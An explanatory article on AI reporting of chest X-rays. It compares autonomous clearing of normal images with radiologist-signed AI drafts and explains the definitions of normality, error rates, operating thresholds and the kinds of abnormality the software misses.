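# Autonomous AI reporting of normal chest X-rays versus AI drafts signed by a radiologist

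## What are the two ways of letting AI report a chest X-ray?

A chest X-ray is a flat, grey-scale picture of the chest. Air looks dark because it lets the rays through, bone looks white because it stops most of them, and the heart, blood vessels and any fluid look grey. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart or a lump that might be cancer. Because structures at different depths overlap in the picture, a small lump behind the heart or a collarbone is easy to miss.

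The chest X-ray is one of the most common medical tests. The monthly counts in NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) add up to about 8.0 million chest X-rays in England between April 2025 and March 2026. General practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) requested about 1.9 million of these directly, and most of the rest came from emergency departments, hospital wards and outpatient clinics. In March 2026, the median time from image to report was two days, and 28% of reports were issued on the same day as the image.

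Software can now write some chest X-ray reports, and hospitals can use it in two ways. In autonomous reporting, the software issues the final report without a radiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading medical images) looking at the image first. So far this applies only to images that the software rates as very probably normal. In draft reporting, the software writes a preliminary report, which becomes final only after a radiologist checks, edits and signs it.

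ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports autonomously. Sectra, the Swedish firm that bought Oxipit in April 2026, says on its page *Oxipit* that ChestLink was the first such product to get European class IIb certification, in 2022. First Read, from the medical AI company Aidoc, writes drafts. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) still described it as investigational in December 2026. The choice is between letting some patients' images go unread by a radiologist and having a radiologist read every image while working from an AI draft.

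### What a report contains and what a signature does

The clinician who requests a chest X-ray writes down the symptoms and what they suspect. The radiologist answers with a report of a page or less, describing which views the radiographer took, how they compare with older images, what is visible, and what it probably means. The radiologist often adds advice, such as repeating the X-ray in a few weeks to make sure that a pneumonia has cleared.

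*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that British radiation rules treat a report as a clinical evaluation, which includes an outcome and its implications and depends on the information in the request. It gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, whose chest X-ray may be normal but who may still need a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray examination that picks up much smaller lumps. Reporting "no abnormality" would describe the chest X-ray correctly but answer the question in the request poorly.

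The text becomes a report when someone signs it. Until then, anyone in the department can change the wording. The signed report goes to the requesting clinician and into the patient's record, and treatment may be based on it. The person who signed is responsible for it. That person is usually a radiologist, though in Britain it may also be a radiographer with extra training.

### One image, three workflows

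In a hypothetical case, a GP requests a chest X-ray for a 64-year-old smoker with a cough that won't clear. The image shows a one-centimetre lump half hidden behind the left collarbone.

In ordinary reporting, the radiographer who takes the image (called a technologist in American hospitals) sees it first. Cleveland Clinic's *Chest X-ray* explains to patients that this person checks the images for blur, retakes them if necessary and sends them to a radiologist. A radiographer may well notice a large collapsed lung and phone someone, but nobody relies on them to find a small lump behind a collarbone.

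The radiologist then opens the image beside the GP's request and any older images, and should find the lump at this stage. If the radiologist misses it and signs a normal report, the only remaining check is the GP, who may decide that the patient's smoking and cough justify a CT scan anyway. Hospital doctors commonly look at the image themselves, sometimes before any report exists, but a GP often has only the text of the report, so the radiologist may be the only doctor who ever sees this patient's X-ray.

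Autonomous reporting begins in the same way, with the request, the radiographer and the check for blur. Software then analyses the image, scores how likely it is to be abnormal, and compares the score with the operating threshold, a cut-off fixed in advance. If the lump pushes the score above the threshold, the image goes to the radiologist much as before. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, ChestLink also gives the image a priority and marks the suspicious areas. In this case, the software does not harm the patient and may help.

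If the score instead falls below the threshold, the software issues a report of "no abnormality" and the image never reaches the radiologist's worklist. The radiographer has seen the image, but only for a few seconds and for another purpose. The GP receives the report and may not have the image. If the report is wrong, the only person well placed to stop the error is a GP who doubts the normal result, and that GP needs a way to have it checked. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, a clinician can ask for a radiologist to review any image that the software has reported.

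Wrongly clearing an abnormal image is more dangerous than wrongly suspecting a normal one, because no radiologist then reads the image and can catch the mistake. A normal image that the software wrongly suspects goes to a radiologist, who would have read it anyway, though Nash and colleagues warn that a stream of false suspicions could bias the radiologist and lead to needless tests. Makers therefore accept many unnecessary referrals to avoid a few false clearances. Oxipit, in a description of ChestLink from around its launch, states that the slightest suspicion sends the image to the hospital's radiologist. The company also concedes that a radiologist knows the patient's history while the software has only the image, and gives this as one reason for limiting the product to normal reports.

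In draft reporting, the software writes a draft report for every image it can handle, normal or not. The software is typically a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. The radiologist views the image alongside the draft, corrects any errors and signs the report. In principle, this keeps all the safeguards of ordinary reporting. If the draft misses a lump behind the collarbone, the radiologist can still find it, and if the radiologist misses it too, the GP can still suspect that something is wrong.

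In practice the radiologist's check may weaken, because someone who has just read a fluent description of clear lungs may search them less carefully. This tendency is called automation bias, and Aidoc (2026) lists it among the known risks of software that writes reports, along with errors and inconsistencies. A draft can also be wrong in more ways than a verdict of normal. It can put a real finding on the wrong side of the chest or describe one that isn't there, and the radiologist has to catch these errors as well as omissions. Healthcare Dive reports that Aidoc expects First Read to cover more than 100 findings, and that a radiologist must sign every report.

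The same program can produce the same report from the same image under either approach. The difference is whether a person has to look at the report before it counts. Before ChestLink had its European certificate, hospitals ran pilots in which it produced preliminary reports and staff monitored them. Oxipit also recommends a similar supervised period at each new hospital before the switch to autonomous use.

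### Software that only sorts or points

Most AI for chest X-rays neither reports normal X-rays on its own nor drafts reports for a radiologist to sign, and readers can easily mistake a claim about one type of product for a claim about another.

Triage software affects when a radiologist reads an image. The US legal definition, as FindLaw reproduces it, covers only software that notifies clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, without marking any spot on the image or removing cases from the reading queue. One example is Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage. According to the regulatory summary that Innolitics reproduces, it looks for only two findings, fluid around the lung and air around the lung (the cause of a collapse), and flags images that seem to contain them. It doesn't rearrange the list; the radiologist sees the flag and chooses what to open first. If the program fails to flag our patient's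 image, a radiologist still reads it in its ordinary turn.

Detection software affects where a radiologist looks. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a DeepHealth product that detects and locates suspected abnormalities, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software might well put a box around the lump behind the collarbone. The radiologist still decides whether the box is right and writes the report.

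Neither type necessarily saves time. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that these tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to check every detection to work out which are false. This partly explains the interest in software that takes over the report itself. Sectra (2026) markets ChestLink by contrasting tools that flag findings with one that completes a defined task alone.

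The types overlap within products. ChestLink sorts and marks the images it doesn't report, and Oxipit's older product, ChestEye, detects 75 findings without reporting anything on its own authority. Useful questions about any chest X-ray software are whether a radiologist sees every image and who wrote the words the radiologist signs.

### Counting the errors

We need five measures to compare these workflows, and we can define them all with one invented table. Suppose a hospital runs autonomous reporting on 1,000 chest X-rays and we know the truth about each one. In a real study, that truth would come from a reference standard, such as a panel of radiologists or a CT scan.

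| | Software reports as normal | Software sends to a radiologist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images | 7 | 693 | 700 |
| Normal images | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of images that are abnormal, which here is 700 of 1,000, or 70%. That is high but plausible for a hospital with many sick and elderly patients.

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the software marks as abnormal, here 693 of 700, or 99%. Specificity is the share of normal images that it marks as normal, here 90 of 300, or 30%. Specificity is this low because the software is set to be cautious about calling an image normal, though 30% would be very poor in most medical tests. Nash and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which real products, at thresholds suited to autonomous use, had sensitivities above 99% and specificities between 28% and 67%.

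Yield is the share of all images that the software reports alone, here 97 of 1,000, or 9.7%. It is easily confused with the share of normal images that the software clears, which is 30% in the table. The two figures can also differ widely in real data. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* covers a 2023 Danish study, led by Louis Plesner, in which ChestLink could have reported up to 28% of the normal images without a radiologist. Most of the study's 1,529 images were abnormal, so the yield was far lower.

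The false omission rate is the share of images called normal that are in fact abnormal: 7 of 97, or 7.2%. About one in every fourteen patients with an autonomous normal report has something on the image after all. This is the same software that detects 99% of abnormal images, and there is no contradiction. Sensitivity compares the seven misses with the 700 abnormal images. The false omission rate compares the same seven with the 97 images that the software cleared, a small pile, because the hospital had few normal images to begin with and the software cleared only a cautious third of them. In general:

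false omission rate = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence)]

In a clinic that serves GPs, where only 200 of 1,000 images are abnormal, software with the same sensitivity and specificity misses 2 abnormal images and clears 240 normal ones. The false omission rate drops to 2 in 242, or 0.8%, and the yield rises to 24%. To bring the false omission rate down to even 1% in the first hospital, with specificity still at 30%, sensitivity would have to reach about 99.9%, which means fewer than one miss among the 700 abnormal images.

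This comparison probably makes the software's results in the clinic look slightly better than they would be. Disease in hospital patients is often large and obvious, while an early cancer in someone who walked in with a cough is harder to see, so sensitivity may well be lower in the clinic. None of the five measures distinguishes a missed cancer from a missed old scar, either. Still, to know how far to trust a normal report, a patient needs the specificity and the prevalence of disease where the software is used, as well as the sensitivity.

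With draft reporting, a radiologist reads all 1,000 images, so the yield is zero, and an omission in a draft harms a patient only if the radiologist fails to correct it. If the software's drafts missed the same seven abnormalities in the first hospital and the radiologist caught five, two would be missing from the signed reports. A radiologist who had come to trust the drafts might catch only one, leaving six missing, and might also overlook some mistakes in the other 993 drafts.

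Autonomous reporting saves all the reading time on 97 images, while draft reporting saves part of the reading time on every image. If all images took equally long to read, drafts would save the radiologist as much time if they made each reading about 10% faster. In the GP clinic, they would have to make each reading about 24% faster.

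## What counts as a normal chest X-ray?

Calculating a sensitivity or a false omission rate requires first sorting the images into normal and abnormal, and radiologists have no agreed rule for doing so. Nash and colleagues note that studies of autonomous reporting take contrasting approaches to this. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, an evaluation at an English hospital trust, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2024) add that the differing definitions make studies hard to compare.

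### From "no finding" to "nothing to act on"

Under the strictest definition, a chest X-ray is normal only if it shows no findings at all. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the 2023 Danish study of ChestLink by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, used this definition and counted chronic changes and anatomical variants as abnormal. A press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), gives examples of X-rays that were classed as abnormal because of minor findings. One 61-year-old woman had a cervical rib, an extra rib at the base of the neck that some people have from birth. Two other women, aged 48 and 64, had slight bony spurs on the spine. The hospitals' own radiologists had reported all three X-rays as normal.

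Radiologists call images like these unremarkable, meaning that there is something to see but nothing that matters. Plesner's group adopted this looser standard in its next study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024). As RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) explains, an X-ray still counted as normal if its only findings were on a predefined list of unremarkable ones. Such a list involves many small decisions. The software in the study can detect up to 124 findings, and its developer classes 39 of them as unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

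In the 2023 study, 28% of the X-rays were normal on the strict definition, compared with 37% on the looser definition in the 2024 study. Both samples came from four Danish hospitals in January 2020, but the two groups of patients weren't identical, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

Other researchers define normality by what the patient needs next. Kumar and colleagues called an X-ray normal if it required no further imaging or follow-up, and *Large-Scale Study on AI’s Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* counted outpatient X-rays with "no actionable disease". Rules like these can be looser than the one in the 2024 Danish study. A radiologist in that study graded the findings that software or hospital reports had missed, and one grade was for findings that belonged in the report but needed no action. An X-ray with such a finding was abnormal in the Danish study,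 but it could have counted as normal under the English rule.

### Who decides, and what they look at

Someone then has to apply the definition to each image. In *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* (Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), three chest radiologists sorted 1,670 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals into five categories, from normal to critical. Panels like this take a lot of radiologists' time, which is expensive. Other researchers use language software to sort the hospital radiologists' original reports into normal and abnormal. *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* (Castilla, D’Amorim and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,045 X-rays from a hospital in São Paulo, and *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) did it for 63,083 from five British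 hospital sites.

| Study | What counted as normal | Who judged | CT scans or earlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, 2023 | No finding, however minor | Two chest radiologists, and a third if they disagreed | Judged on the findings in the X-ray |
| *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, 2024 | No finding, or only findings on an "unremarkable" list | Two chest radiologists, and a third if they disagreed | Earlier X-rays used to grade the misses |
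| Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024 | No finding, with four grades of abnormality | Three chest radiologists, by majority | Neither, but readers saw the original report and the patient's history |
| Kumar and colleagues, 2024 | No need for further imaging or follow-up | Two radiologists, by consensus | Readers saw the original report; later tests checked for the two misses |
| Castilla and colleagues, 2025 | Original report described a normal X-ray | One senior radiologist's report, sorted by a language model | Only what that radiologist had used |
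| Storey and colleagues, 2026 | Original report labelled normal | A radiologist's report, sorted by language software; experts reviewed disagreements | Only what that radiologist had used |

Relying on old reports has its own problems. Storey and colleagues discarded 412 cases that the language software had labelled wrongly. Their experts reviewed only the X-rays on which the AI and the report disagreed, so an abnormality that both had missed would have counted as a correct normal result. Castilla and colleagues selected abnormal X-rays whose reports contained at least one of seven words, such as "pneumonia" or "nodule". An X-ray showing only an old fracture could be left out of both the normal and abnormal groups, and borderline images like this make normality hard to define.

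A panel's verdict can also be uncertain, because its members disagree. At its more cautious setting, the software in the Dutch study cleared four X-rays that the panel had classed as urgent. All three radiologists had agreed on one, a mass beside the left lung root that a CT scan confirmed. They had split two to one on the other three. One of those three showed a small nodule, which the patient's older CT scans revealed to be a harmless, stable lymph node. If the panel had had access to those scans, it might well have counted one fewer miss.

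In the English study, the panel's decisions matched the original reports almost perfectly. This is weak evidence that radiologists agree about what is normal, because the panel members had read those reports before deciding.

### Hard cases

A healed rib fracture makes an X-ray abnormal under the strict definition. Schalekamp and colleagues also classed it as clinically relevant, a grade above wear in the spine. But Kumar and colleagues say that old rib fractures may not need a radiologist's attention, and suspect that they caused some of the software's false alarms. TRIA, the Brazilian product that Castilla and colleagues tested, is designed to give low priority to bones and the spine.

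Whether an enlarged heart counts as normal depends on how long it has been enlarged. A heart that has stayed the same size for ten years in a patient already under treatment may call for nothing new, but one that was a normal size last spring calls for prompt action if the patient is now breathless. The two X-rays can look the same, and radiologists know they need an older X-ray to distinguish them. AuntMinnie's *Irish give top tips for dying art of plain film* passes on the advice that "old films are your best friend". Yet neither ChestLink in the 2023 Danish study nor Lunit INSIGHT CXR3 in the Dutch study took earlier X-rays into account. Software with that limit has to send every X-ray showing an enlarged heart to a radiologist or risk clearing some in which the heart has recently grown.

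Surgery raises a similar problem. Wires holding the breastbone together after a heart operation are harmless, and the Dutch panel graded them as clinically irrelevant. The panel graded air around the lung as critical, though a small amount is expected in the first days after part of a lung is removed. Nash and colleagues therefore want any definition to separate expected or stable changes after an operation from those that need urgent treatment. To do that, a reader has to know what the operation was and when it happened.

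A tube in the right position is also a harmless finding, but the same tube a few centimetres further in may be dangerous. Schalekamp and colleagues put medical devices in their lowest grade of abnormality and misplaced ones in the highest. Radiologists can disagree about whether a device is misplaced. In the 2024 Danish study, a 64-year-old man had a catheter that had possibly slipped into a side vein in the chest. The hospital reported the X-ray as unremarkable, but the researchers counted it as a critical miss. A rule that allows tubes would be unsafe unless the software can also judge where the tip lies.

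Children need a different standard. In a baby, the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone that shrinks with age, can make the centre of the chest look abnormally wide. Healing rib fractures may be trivial in an adult but raise suspicion of abuse in a child. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, which tested a product for adults on children, counted a widened centre of the chest as relevant only if a mass had caused it. The radiologist who set the reference standard could use CT scans, laboratory results and the child's history. Most studies leave children out. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies and found only two that included patients under 18.

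Few older people have a normal X-ray under the strict definition. An 80-year-old with chronic lung disease may have over-inflated lungs, thickened airways and old scars, all of which their doctor already knows about. Nash and colleagues observe that "normal" may mean something different for such a patient than for a healthy young one. But a definition that accepts long-standing changes has to specify which ones count as normal. The Dutch panel treated mild airway changes as irrelevant and changes in the lung's supporting tissue as urgent. It split two to one on minor scarring that might have come from old tuberculosis.

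### A normal image is not a normal patient

A patient can be ill even if everyone agrees that their X-ray is normal. The lifelong smoker in Nash and colleagues' example may still need a CT scan after a normal result, because the risk of cancer was high to begin with and the result only lowers it. A healthy 25-year-old who needs an X-ray for a visa would normally need no further tests after the same result.

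Software that has only the image can't tell the two patients apart. In RSNA's account of the 2024 study, Louis Plesner says the software's mistakes were, on average, more serious for patients than the radiologists', probably because radiologists interpret what they see in light of the clinical situation.

The reference standard determines whether a tumour that nobody can see on the X-ray counts against the software. If a panel judges only the X-ray, a normal result is correct. If the standard is a CT scan, the same result is a miss. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists found abnormalities on CT and then decided whether each one was reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. It is fair not to penalise the software for abnormalities the image doesn't show. But a GP who wants to know whether a patient has cancer also needs to know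 how many tumours the X-rays didn't show.

A CT scan can also rule out an abnormality suspected on an X-ray. The English study counted its two misses equally, but one was a fullness near the right lung root in a patient whose follow-up CT scan was normal, and the other turned out to be cancer.

### How the definition changes the results

A looser definition of normal can improve a study's results without any change in the software. In the 2023 Danish study, the software cleared 130 X-rays, of which ten were abnormal on the strict definition, a false omission rate of 7.7%. Nine of the ten had only unremarkable findings. If the researchers had accepted those as normal, the software would have missed only one abnormal X-ray, and the false omission rate would have been 0.8%. The study's rate of autonomous reporting, which includes only correctly cleared X-rays, would have risen from 7.8% to 8.4%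 of all images.

The yield can rise much further if a hospital uses the looser definition to justify a bolder operating threshold. Schalekamp and colleagues tried their software at two thresholds. At the cautious one it cleared 314 of the 1,670 X-rays, or 19%. At the maker's default, which was meant for detecting disease and not for clearing normal images, it cleared 753, or 45%. Their counts make it possible to work out the false omission rate under three definitions:

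| Findings that count as misses | Cautious threshold, 314 cleared | Default threshold, 753 cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Any finding | 60 (19.1%) | 311 (41.3%) |
| Clinically relevant, urgent or critical | 15 (4.8%) | 109 (14.5%) |
| Urgent or critical only | 4 (1.3%) | 28 (3.7%) |

Suppose a hospital will accept errors in up to 5% of its autonomous normal reports. If it counts any missed finding as an error, it can't use either threshold. If it ignores clinically irrelevant findings, it can use the cautious threshold and report 19% of the X-rays without a radiologist. If it counts only urgent and critical findings, it can also use the default threshold, which raises the share to 45%. It would then issue normal reports for 81 patients with clinically relevant findings, a category that includes enlarged hearts.

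A looser definition of normal can be reasonable. Few GPs want to hear about every bony spur, and hospital radiologists already leave many such findings out of their reports. In the 2023 Danish study, their reports identified 72% of the X-rays with any abnormality but 93.5% of those with a critical one. Some of that gap is probably trivial findings that the radiologists saw and chose not to mention. The strict definition therefore makes radiologists look worse than they are when researchers compare them with software that flags almost everything. The danger of a looser definition is that it might treat a finding as harmless when it is harmless only in some patients.

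These differences also weaken any attempt to pool the evidence. Vasilev and colleagues rated the certainty of their evidence as low, partly because reference standards varied between studies. Among the studies that specified how many abnormalities they covered, the number ranged from 9 to 75. In the review, the share of X-rays sorted without a radiologist ranged from 15% to 99.8%, but this range mixes different measures. The figures for the 2023 Danish study (28%) and the Dutch study (53%) are shares of the normal X-rays, not of all X-rays.

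Nash and colleagues propose that the profession agree on a definition of "normal", or that regulators set its limits, before hospitals use autonomous reporting. They also want manufacturers to disclose the criteria they used to develop and test their products. Agreement will be difficult, since a single list of harmless findings can't easily cover a baby, a surgical patient and an 80-year-old with scarred lungs. A definition could limit autonomous reporting to groups for whom the list works, such as adults who have had no chest surgery and were referred by a GP.

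Disclosure could come sooner, and a good reason to require it is that companies gain from a definition that lets their software clear more images. They also help to write the evidence. Siemens Healthineers funded *Using AI to Identify Chest Radiographs with No Actionable Disease*, and some of the paper's authors are company employees. A list of the findings accepted as normal would help buyers, but counts of the misses in each category, like those that Schalekamp and colleagues published, would help them more. A hospital that disagreed with the maker about old rib fractures or enlarged hearts could then calculate the error rate under its own definition.

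## How does software decide to report an image without a radiologist?

The software first checks that the chest X-ray is of a kind it may report. It then scores the image for signs of disease, combines the scores into one number and compares that number with the operating threshold. Depending on the result, it either issues a normal report or passes the image to a radiologist.

ChestLink generates a normal report if it is confident that an X-ray has "no actionable radiological findings", according to the intended-use text in Hardian Health's article *Autonomous Radiology AI*. This standard is looser than the "no abnormalities" in Oxipit's marketing. Hardian Health, a consultancy with no ties to Oxipit, found no public statement of whether the product was meant for outpatients, emergency patients or both.

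### Which images are eligible

*Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings* (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Oxipit's ChestLink on Finnish primary care patients. One author worked for Oxipit. According to the paper, ChestLink can issue a normal report only for an adult who stood for the X-ray, with the rays passing from back to front. That excludes children and most patients too ill to leave their beds. Radiographers usually take bedside X-rays from the front, which makes the heart look bigger than it is.

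These exclusions reduce the yield. In the Dutch study, it fell from 19% to 15% at the cautious threshold when Schalekamp and colleagues included the bedside, children's and incomplete X-rays in the total.

An image can also be of the right kind but too poor to report, because the patient had turned slightly or the picture cuts off part of the lungs. One solution is a separate quality check. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, built a set of such tools and tested them with data from 39 centres in seven countries. Another is to train the main software to treat a bad image as abnormal, so that it goes to a radiologist. The Korean company Lunit did this with a model described in AuntMinnie's *Can ‘normal filtering’ AI save radiologists time?*

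Software still calls some poor-quality images normal. Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, studied red dot, a product from their own company, Behold.ai, at two English hospital trusts. Radiologists checked every X-ray that the software had called normal and disagreed with 36 of 930. They judged none of the 36 errors clinically significant, but nine involved images too poor to be called normal. Four cut off the lower corners of the lungs, where fluid tends to collect, three cut off the tops of the lungs, and two showed a rotated patient. The Finnish researchers removed images like these before their test, so their results don't show how ChestLink would handle them.

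### From many scores to one

Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, the software in the Dutch study, scores each X-ray from 0 to 100 for each of ten abnormalities. Lunit had not designed it to recognise normal X-rays, so Schalekamp and colleagues made a normality score by subtracting the highest of the ten scores from 100. An X-ray that scores 12 for a nodule and less than 5 for everything else has a normality score of 88. They used the highest score because one high score is then enough to send the image to a radiologist, whereas an average could have hidden it among nine low ones.

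Red dot averages scores across models instead of abnormalities. It contains several neural networks, each trained on about 150,000 X-rays. Each network scores the whole image from 0 (normal) to 1 (abnormal), and the software takes the mean. Averaging reduces the effect of any single network's errors, but it could also produce a low score for an image with a faint lump that only one network detects.

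Less is public about how ChestLink decides. *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, a news item from around the time of its launch, explains that ChestLink runs ChestEye on the image and writes a report only if ChestEye finds none of the 75 abnormalities it looks for. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, a study of another Oxipit product, explains that that product's detector calculates a probability for each finding. Oxipit's descriptions of ChestLink give no threshold and no formula for combining the results.

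### Why the software can pass on every doubtful image

Deciding that an X-ray is clearly normal is much easier than reporting it. The software doesn't have to name the disease or correctly identify what it has found, as long as it marks abnormal X-rays as abnormal. When Castilla and colleagues tested TRIA in São Paulo, it missed a cloudy patch in the lung on 38 X-rays but still marked 25 of them as abnormal, so a radiologist would have seen those 25. Marking a normal X-ray as abnormal mostly just adds to a radiologist's reading time. The software that Kumar and colleagues tested sometimes mistook the shadow of a nipple for a cloudy patch, an error a radiologist can usually dismiss quickly.

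Oxipit describes its target as X-rays that would look normal to any radiologist, which excludes many normal ones. In the Finnish study, ChestLink correctly cleared 36% of the X-rays without significant findings, and radiologists would still have had to read the rest. That share has ranged from 10% to 55% in other sets of images, according to the study.

A low score shows only that the software found nothing abnormal. A healthy chest and a chest with a lump that the software can't detect may get the same score. Rules that send uncertain images to a radiologist won't catch such a lump, because the software doesn't score the image as uncertain.

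### Setting the threshold

Suppose the software gives each X-ray a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and clears every image that scores below a threshold. The invented GP clinic from earlier, where 200 of 1,000 images are abnormal, can show what happens when a hospital moves that threshold.

| Operating threshold | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among them | False omission rate | Misses among the newly cleared X-rays |
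|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 0 | 0% | |
| 10 | 242 | 2 | 0.8% | 2 of 152 (1.3%) |
| 20 | 448 | 8 | 1.8% | 6 of 206 (2.9%) |
| 30 | 580 | 20 | 3.4% | 12 of 132 (9.1%) |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 30 more than doubles the yield, from 24% to 58%, but the software misses ten times as many abnormal X-rays. The last column matters most to a hospital considering a higher threshold. Going from 20 to 30 clears another 132 X-rays, and one in eleven of these is abnormal. The overall false omission rate at 30 is only 3.4% because it also counts the easier images cleared at lower thresholds.

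Software can clear more unremarkable X-rays if it is allowed to miss more abnormal ones. AuntMinnie gives results at three thresholds from a 2024 Danish study. When the software missed 0.1%, 1% and 2% of the abnormal X-rays, it cleared 24.5%, 47.1% and 52.7% of the unremarkable ones, respectively. Going from 1% to 2% doubled the misses but cleared only another 5.6% of the unremarkable X-rays.

The top row of the table shows no errors, but 90 X-rays are too few to establish that the threshold is perfectly safe. As a rule of thumb, if there are no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is 3.3%. A threshold that looks perfect can also fail on a larger scale. *The Feasibility of Double Automated Reading of Chest Radiographic Screening Results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Moscow of three products set to a sensitivity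 of 100%. In 2024 the products sorted 575,549 screening X-rays and cleared 315,491 of them, but experts later found abnormalities in 411 of the cleared X-rays.

The right threshold also depends on the hospital, since equipment and patients differ. Behold.ai calculated a separate threshold for each English trust from about 1,000 of that trust's earlier X-rays. For the study, Smith and colleagues then adjusted both thresholds so that the software cleared 20% of the X-rays at each trust. Fixing this share makes hospitals easy to compare, but it is risky in routine use because, if more of the patients were ill, the software would have to clear more doubtful images to reach 20%.

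### How Oxipit introduces ChestLink

Oxipit recommends three stages at each new hospital. The first is retrospective analysis, in which ChestLink processes X-rays that radiologists have already reported, possibly covering a couple of years. Oxipit estimates how many X-rays ChestLink could report at that hospital and reviews each case in which ChestLink detected nothing but the radiologist described a finding.

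In the second stage, supervised operation, ChestLink processes new X-rays as they arrive, while radiologists remain responsible for every report. Staff from Oxipit and the hospital investigate any disagreements. Oxipit has described ChestLink at this stage both as running in the background and as producing preliminary reports that staff monitor. The difference matters because preliminary reports can cause automation bias.

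In the third stage, autonomous reporting, ChestLink issues the final normal reports, and the hospital can trace each one on a dashboard. Oxipit says the auditing continues, but there is no longer a radiologist's report to compare with each normal result, so the hospital needs other checks.

The first two stages can reveal a threshold that is badly wrong for a hospital, but not an abnormality that both ChestLink and the radiologist missed. In an example RSNA describes from the 2023 Danish study, a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness had a very faint pneumonia on his X-ray. ChestLink classified the image as normal, and so did the hospital's report, so a retrospective analysis would have counted it as a success. A CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia.

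Several of the figures about ChestLink come only from its manufacturer, Oxipit. The company says the software can automate 15% to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting, and that at one clinic it reports up to 80% of routine healthy X-rays. Oxipit also reported no clinically relevant errors in its pilots, which covered more than 500,000 images according to *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*. Hardian Health pointed out that Oxipit had not explained how it determined which images were truly normal.

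Oxipit's claim of a sensitivity above 99% has better support, since the Danish researchers measured 99.1%. But they found a yield of only about 8%, roughly half the low end of Oxipit's range, while the Finnish yield was 18%. The Danish sample's high share of abnormal X-rays probably explains much of the gap. Even in that sample, ChestLink correctly cleared a larger share of X-rays from outpatients (11.6%).

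### What gets through

AI products often miss small, faint nodules. In Moscow, most of the missed nodules measured 10 millimetres or less, although the products also missed 12 larger ones. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* (2026) tested three AI systems on X-rays from people screened for lung cancer. All three detected fewer of the lesions that were harder to see, and detection fell most steeply among the least visible. The Moscow products also missed many cloudy patches low in the lungs, where the lung looks less transparent and blood vessels overlap the disease.

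Some abnormalities are clearly visible, but the software wasn't trained to detect them. Schalekamp and colleagues suggest that their software missed the mass beside the left lung root because it checks for widening of the centre of the chest only in the upper part. Taking the highest of the ten scores doesn't help if none of them covers the abnormality. Training can create a similar gap. Behold.ai trained red dot on 45 kinds of abnormality and treated any X-ray without one of these labels as normal, so an X-ray showing a rare disease outside the 45 could have been used as an example of a healthy chest.

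The views the software uses also matter, because some abnormalities show only from the side. In the Finnish study, ChestLink used only frontal images, and the researchers counted findings visible only from the side as insignificant, which made the software's results look better. By the 2023 Danish study, ChestLink was using both views.

Another risk is that incorrect information lets through X-rays from patients outside the intended population. Schalekamp and colleagues excluded bedside and children's X-rays by using the labels stored with the images or by looking at the images. With an autonomous system, nobody looks at the images, so the software may score a bedside X-ray as if it were eligible when it is mislabelled as a standing one.

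### Requiring two systems to agree

A hospital could reduce these errors by running two independent systems and issuing a normal report only if both classify the X-ray as normal. Vasilev and colleagues propose this for screening and expect it to eliminate clinically significant errors.

The benefit depends on how often the systems make the same mistakes:

chance that both miss an abnormality = chance that A misses it × chance that B misses it when A has

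Suppose systems A and B each miss 1% of abnormal X-rays. If their errors were unrelated, B would also miss 1% of the X-rays that A missed, and together they would miss one abnormal X-ray in 10,000. If B missed half of the X-rays that A missed, the pair would miss one in 200, still half as many as A alone. If B missed all of them, adding B would not reduce the number missed. Some overlap is likely, because a faint nodule behind a rib is hard for any system to detect, and developers may train their products on similar images and labels.

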